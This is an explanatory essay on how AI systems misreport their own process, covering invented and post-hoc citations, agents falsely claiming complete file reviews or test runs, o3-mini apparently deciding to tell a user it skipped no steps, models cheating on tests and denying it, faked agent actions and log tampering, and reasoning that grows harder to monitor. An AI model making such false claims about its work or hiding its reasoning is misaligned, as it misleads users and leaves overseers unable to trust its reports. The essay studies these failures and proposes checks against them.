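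Systems that search the web invent links less often. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten models from 2024 and 2025 gave in answer to 100 research questions. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no record of it. By that measure, the models invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The highest rate was 13.3%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it wrote long research reports. OpenAI's equivalent invented 3.5%. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed. But for four of the OpenAI models, none of the dead links were in the archive, which is hard to explain if the models had visited the pages.

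People then copy these references into their own work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, contained 8,140 invented references in August 2025. These were spread thinly across many papers, which suggests that ordinary authors accept a few references from AI systems without looking them up.

A real page that doesn't support the statement is harder to catch, because a reader who clicks the link and sees a respectable website may not check further. In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues asked seven models 800 medical questions and compared each statement with the source the model gave for it. Even GPT-4o with web search, which did best, gave sources that failed to support about 30% of its statements. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a patient can't confirm it from the source given.

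Software can remove most of the dead links. When Rao and colleagues let newer models check and correct their links, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a working link can still lead to an irrelevant page, and a model that swaps a dead link for a live one without changing its answer may have replaced an invented reference with one it found afterwards.

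### References found afterwards

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a citation shows where an answer came from. In one example, they gave a small open model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the," to the end of a plot summary of an unrelated Batman programme and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

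The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, it moved only in a few answers that repeated a sentence. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers did no better, which makes sense because their training rewarded only the answer.

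We can't tell from these figures how many of the original citations were false. A model may have learned during training who played the Joker and ignored all five passages, yet kept citing the right one. Or it may have used the Ledger passage and then chosen the citation number by an unreliable method. The experiment does show that matching words can determine which source a model cites, so a reader can't treat the citation as a record of where the answer came from. The models tested were far smaller than the leading ones, which may behave differently.

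Finding a reference after reaching an answer isn't always dishonest. A solicitor who knows a rule by heart may look up a case to cite for it, which gives her client something to check. Footnotes often serve only to show readers where they can confirm a claim. But it is misleading for a system to present such a reference as the reason for its answer. Suppose ten studies have tested whether a supplement helps people sleep, and two found by chance that it does. A system that reads all ten before answering will say the benefit is doubtful. One that starts with the answer that the supplement works, then searches for support, will find one of the two and cite it. It would have found such a study whether or not the supplement worked, so the citation should hardly change the reader's mind.

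### Checks that never took place

In April 2025 the research group Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model that could not run code in the tests but often claimed it had done so. In one conversation the model said it had run a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a large prime number, and the model said it had tested the one it gave. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake and still claimed to have run a test.

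Later models have tools and can do much of what they say. People can check whether they did it, because the software around them logs every file they open and every command they run. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used these logs to check twelve models on five tasks, such as reviewing a company's code for security faults. They asked each model to review a set of files and report how it had done so. They were lenient, counting a file as covered if the model had seen a single line that appeared only in that file. Another model then judged what the reviewing model had claimed about its coverage.

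| Model | Reviews that missed at least one file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. All 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports contained false statements, but only 8 of Grok-4.6's 62 did, so a rule that forbade only false statements would not cover the other 54.

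Smyth and colleagues had also planted faults in the files. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults, compared with 32% for models that had looked at every file. When the models making the false claim reported the 42% they did find, the content was true but the account of the process was false. A developer who receives such a report learns about a real fault but also thinks that a thorough search found nothing else. Models that admitted they had not looked at every file missed 77%, but their users knew that the rest still needed checking.

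There were only five tasks, all deliberately tedious, so these rates won't hold for all work. Agents seem more reliable about quick checks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. The author could read the actions of two of them, and in all 288 steps those two ran the software's tests before reporting back. This fits an explanation suggested by Smyth and colleagues, that longer tasks take more effort to do, while claiming to have done them still takes little.

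Developers also report the fault in their system cards, which describe a new model's tests and known problems. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims." According to the Opus 5 card, the model can also pass on claims from its subagents (other AI agents it delegates work to) without verifying them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it found in coding work.

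OpenAI has attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. With the later GPT-5.6 models, 94% of incomplete reviews were still misleading. That doesn't prove the training failed, since a model may learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

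Asking the model afterwards is not a dependable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks broke the rules, and that most would not admit it when asked. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the blogger peralice describes a subtler case from a couple of days' testing. Claude Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice first suspected the grading software had wrongly flagged it. On a closer look, the numbers the model said its solutions used were slightly different from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

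### How a model adds 36 and 59

A log of a model's actions can't show whether it worked something out in the way it describes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined such a case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95. To see how, they built a simplified copy of the model whose parts they could interpret and traced which parts had influenced the answer. They found that two calculations had run side by side, and they checked this by altering those parts in the model itself.

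1. One estimated the rough size of the sum, at about 92.
2. The other worked out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. It presumably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and learned separately to do addition by being trained to produce the right numbers.

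The schoolbook explanation is a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95. If a child asks "How do you get 95?", she probably wants a method she can use, so explaining how to carry the 1 is much better than describing how the system actually got the answer. But "How did *you* get it?" may also be a question about what the system did, and then the schoolbook explanation is false because the system didn't use that method.

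How the model reached its answer matters to someone deciding how far to trust it. Carrying works for numbers of any length. Combining a rough estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is within 5 of the right answer, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. The estimate of 92 was about 3% too low. If an estimate of 3,604 + 5,951 could be off by 3% in either direction, more than fifty numbers in that range would have the right last digit. Models presumably have other ways of handling longer sums, but a user who believes the model carried digits will wrongly think this gives her a reason to trust its next answer.

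### Hints that go unmentioned

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may be incomplete. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

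*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out the hint, mentioning it as little as 25% of the time in some conditions. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher but less certain rates, with models acknowledging the hints 69.7% of the time according to one automated grader and 82.6% according to another. Much of the disagreement was over hints about what the user already believed, where it is hard to say whether a passing mention counts as admitting an influence. The paper also found that models' final answers tended to leave out influences their reasoning had mentioned, but it measured this only roughly, by searching for keywords.

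If the professor happens to be right, the model that follows him gives a correct answer and may support it with a sound argument that played no part in its choice. The model is then like the pupil who copies the right answer and adds working she didn't use to reach it.

Another test compares a model's answers with and without written reasoning. If they are the same, the model may have settled on its answer before writing the reasoning, but it may also have reasoned honestly to the answer it would have guessed. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about this test, because answers in its experiments mostly stayed the same when the model had a strong initial belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak.

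Most users don't see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows summaries of it and that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A user who reads a summary relies on it to match the written reasoning, and on the written reasoning to match what the model did.

By late 2026, written reasoning was becoming a less complete guide to what models do. In September, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better basic training can solve more without writing anything down, and that later training can make them better at controlling what their reasoning shows. OpenAI expects more capable models to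 be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks several properties that make it possible to monitor models. Many of these are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

Training can also make a model's written reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. This helped with three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less revealing. But reasoning can predict an answer without having caused it. For example, a written step about carrying the 1 can perfectly predict the sum 95 even if the model added the numbers another way.

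### Error, deception or something between

A false claim about process looks more like deception when the system had the truth available. A coding agent that says it has read a file can check the record of its actions in the text it is working from. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no such record of how it did the addition that produced 95. Transluce suggested that o3 sometimes had the same problem. The system discarded o3's written reasoning after each reply, so o3 no longer had access to it when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer.

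Halstead and Westover give an example that looks more deliberate. They asked o3-mini to factor 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407. After a few rough checks, the model decided that the number was prime. In the summary of its reasoning, it appears to note that it had skipped steps, against its instructions, and then to decide to tell the user that it hadn't. They admit that they chose this example because it is so blatant. The answer was also wrong, so this isn't a case of true content. But the assurance that no steps were skipped would have been just as false if the number had been prime.

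Other cases look more like improvisation. Programmers often write things like "I ran this on my laptop," and a model trained on their writing may produce the same remark because it fits the conversation. This can happen without any aim of creating a false belief.

On Krstić's functional account, the claims are deceptive only if training favoured them because they misled someone. Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Graders may have rewarded reports of unfinished work because they couldn't tell it was unfinished, which would make the claims deceptive. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, and only began to claim things they hadn't done when the work got harder. The false claims would then be errors, though a user who relied on them would be no better off.

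"Deception" seems too strong a word for the model's explanation of how it did the addition, though "error" also seems too weak. The model described its method without any evidence about it, which violates Grice's maxim against saying things without adequate evidence. The explanation would have been just as unsupported if the model had happened to carry the 1. But once its researchers discover that such explanations are guesses, a developer that sells them as a record of the model's thinking is like the producer who gets letters praising his "archive recordings" and doesn't correct them.

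### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of AI systems could reply that people are no better. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited the stockings' quality. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

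This is a fair reply to anyone who says Haiku lied about how it did the sum. The shoppers weren't lying either, since they had no access to the real cause and offered a plausible one, apparently without noticing the difference.

But the reply doesn't excuse the other two claims. People are often wrong about why they preferred something, as the shoppers were about the stockings, but an accountant who has opened half the receipts and says she checked them all is seldom making an honest mistake. If she makes a habit of it, we call her careless or dishonest.

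We also don't simply accept people's accounts of themselves when much depends on them. Scientists keep notebooks, auditors keep working papers, and medical researchers hide from doctors which patients received the drug, partly because sincere people misjudge what influenced them. An AI system that talks to millions of people needs similar precautions, and it is easier to get a model to say that its explanation is a reconstruction than to get every person to say so.

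### A rule for claims about process

The following rule covers all three claims.

An AI system should claim only the checks it has made and cite only what it has consulted. It may offer a reference it found afterwards as support, but not as the answer's source. If someone asks how it reached an answer and it has no record of the process, it should say that its explanation is a reconstruction, or offer it only as a way to confirm the answer. If it did only part of what the user asked, it should say which part.

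Developers can test much of this by comparing what a system says with the log of what it did, as Smyth and colleagues did, though logs are more useful for some questions than others.

| Claim | What a log can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests" | Whether the tests ran, and what the result was | Whether they tested the part that matters |
| "This paper says so" | Whether the system opened the paper before or after it first gave the answer | Whether the paper supports the claim, or influenced the answer |
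| "I read the whole file" | Which lines reached the model | Whether the model made any use of them |
| "I worked it out this way" | What the model wrote before answering | The computation that produced the answer |

Someone still has to read the paper to see whether it supports the claim. To find out whether the paper influenced the answer, researchers can remove it and ask again, or change what it says. They can test a model's explanation similarly. If the explanation for turning down a loan application is that the applicant's income was too low, they can raise the income and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Interpretability research like Lindsey and colleagues' can go further, but it takes a lot of work, and they said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

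Logs can be wrong too. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the author's software recorded that one agent read a rules file at every step, including 36 steps when the file didn't exist. An agent may also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions. A log is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it and somebody has checked that it records what it should.

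Users rarely see these logs, so the software around the model could add to each answer a short list of the pages the model opened and the code it ran. The model wouldn't write this list, so it couldn't embellish it. The choir's treasurer would see at a glance that the system hadn't gone through her declarations.

One objection to marking reconstructions is that users would soon stop noticing the mark if it appeared on every explanation. But the system doesn't need the mark when someone only wants a method, because an instruction like "To add these, start with the ones" doesn't describe what the model did. The assistant could also have answered the treasurer without a mark by saying, "£1,250, if every donor has signed a declaration. I haven't checked that. Gift Aid adds 25p to each pound, so you can confirm the figure by dividing £5,000 by four."
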